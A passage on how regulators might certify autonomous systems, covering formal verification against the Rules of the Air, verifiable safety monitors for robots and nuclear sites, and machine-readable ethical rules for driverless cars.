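A regulator could do this through certification. Fisher, Collins and colleagues write in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* that certification often includes verifying a system against essential requirements set by a regulator. For unmanned aircraft, Fisher says it is clearly impossible to prove that the agent is equivalent to a human pilot. His group instead checked the agent against some of the Rules of the Air, as evidence for certification.

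Recent accounts of what regulators want mostly concern safety. Benjumea and colleagues report that standards and regulators in fields such as nuclear power and aerospace require strong guarantees that an autonomous system meets its safety requirements. In the UK, where the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's plan for 2025–2028 covers 17 old nuclear sites, they see a need for safety systems that are verifiable, independent and diverse. Diverse systems use different designs, so a single fault is less likely to disable all of them. Farrell and colleagues describe a monitor in a simulated warehouse that checks the distance between a robot and a worker against limits derived from standards for collaborative robots. Their June 2026 report still lists producing adequate evidence for certification as an open challenge.

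A minimum distance is much easier to write into a standard than a ranking of values. In 2017, Charisi and colleagues noted that the British standard on robot ethics, BS 8611, set out ethical issues to consider but did not prescribe requirements, and that there were not yet any standards for certifying a machine's ethics. They also reported that Germany's transport ministry planned to require driverless cars to damage property rather than injure people, and to forbid them from classifying people by age or size. A regulator could check the rule about property by reading a ranked list of values. Checking the rule about classification would mean inspecting the planner and the sensors, because that rule limits what the machine may include in its annotations.

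Charisi and colleagues propose storing a machine's ethical rules in a standard, readable format that regulators can open and hackers cannot alter. They accept that fully verifying a complex system is unrealistic and that proofs can supply only some of the evidence. They suggest stating clearly how much of the system has been verified and letting the regulator, manufacturer or user decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
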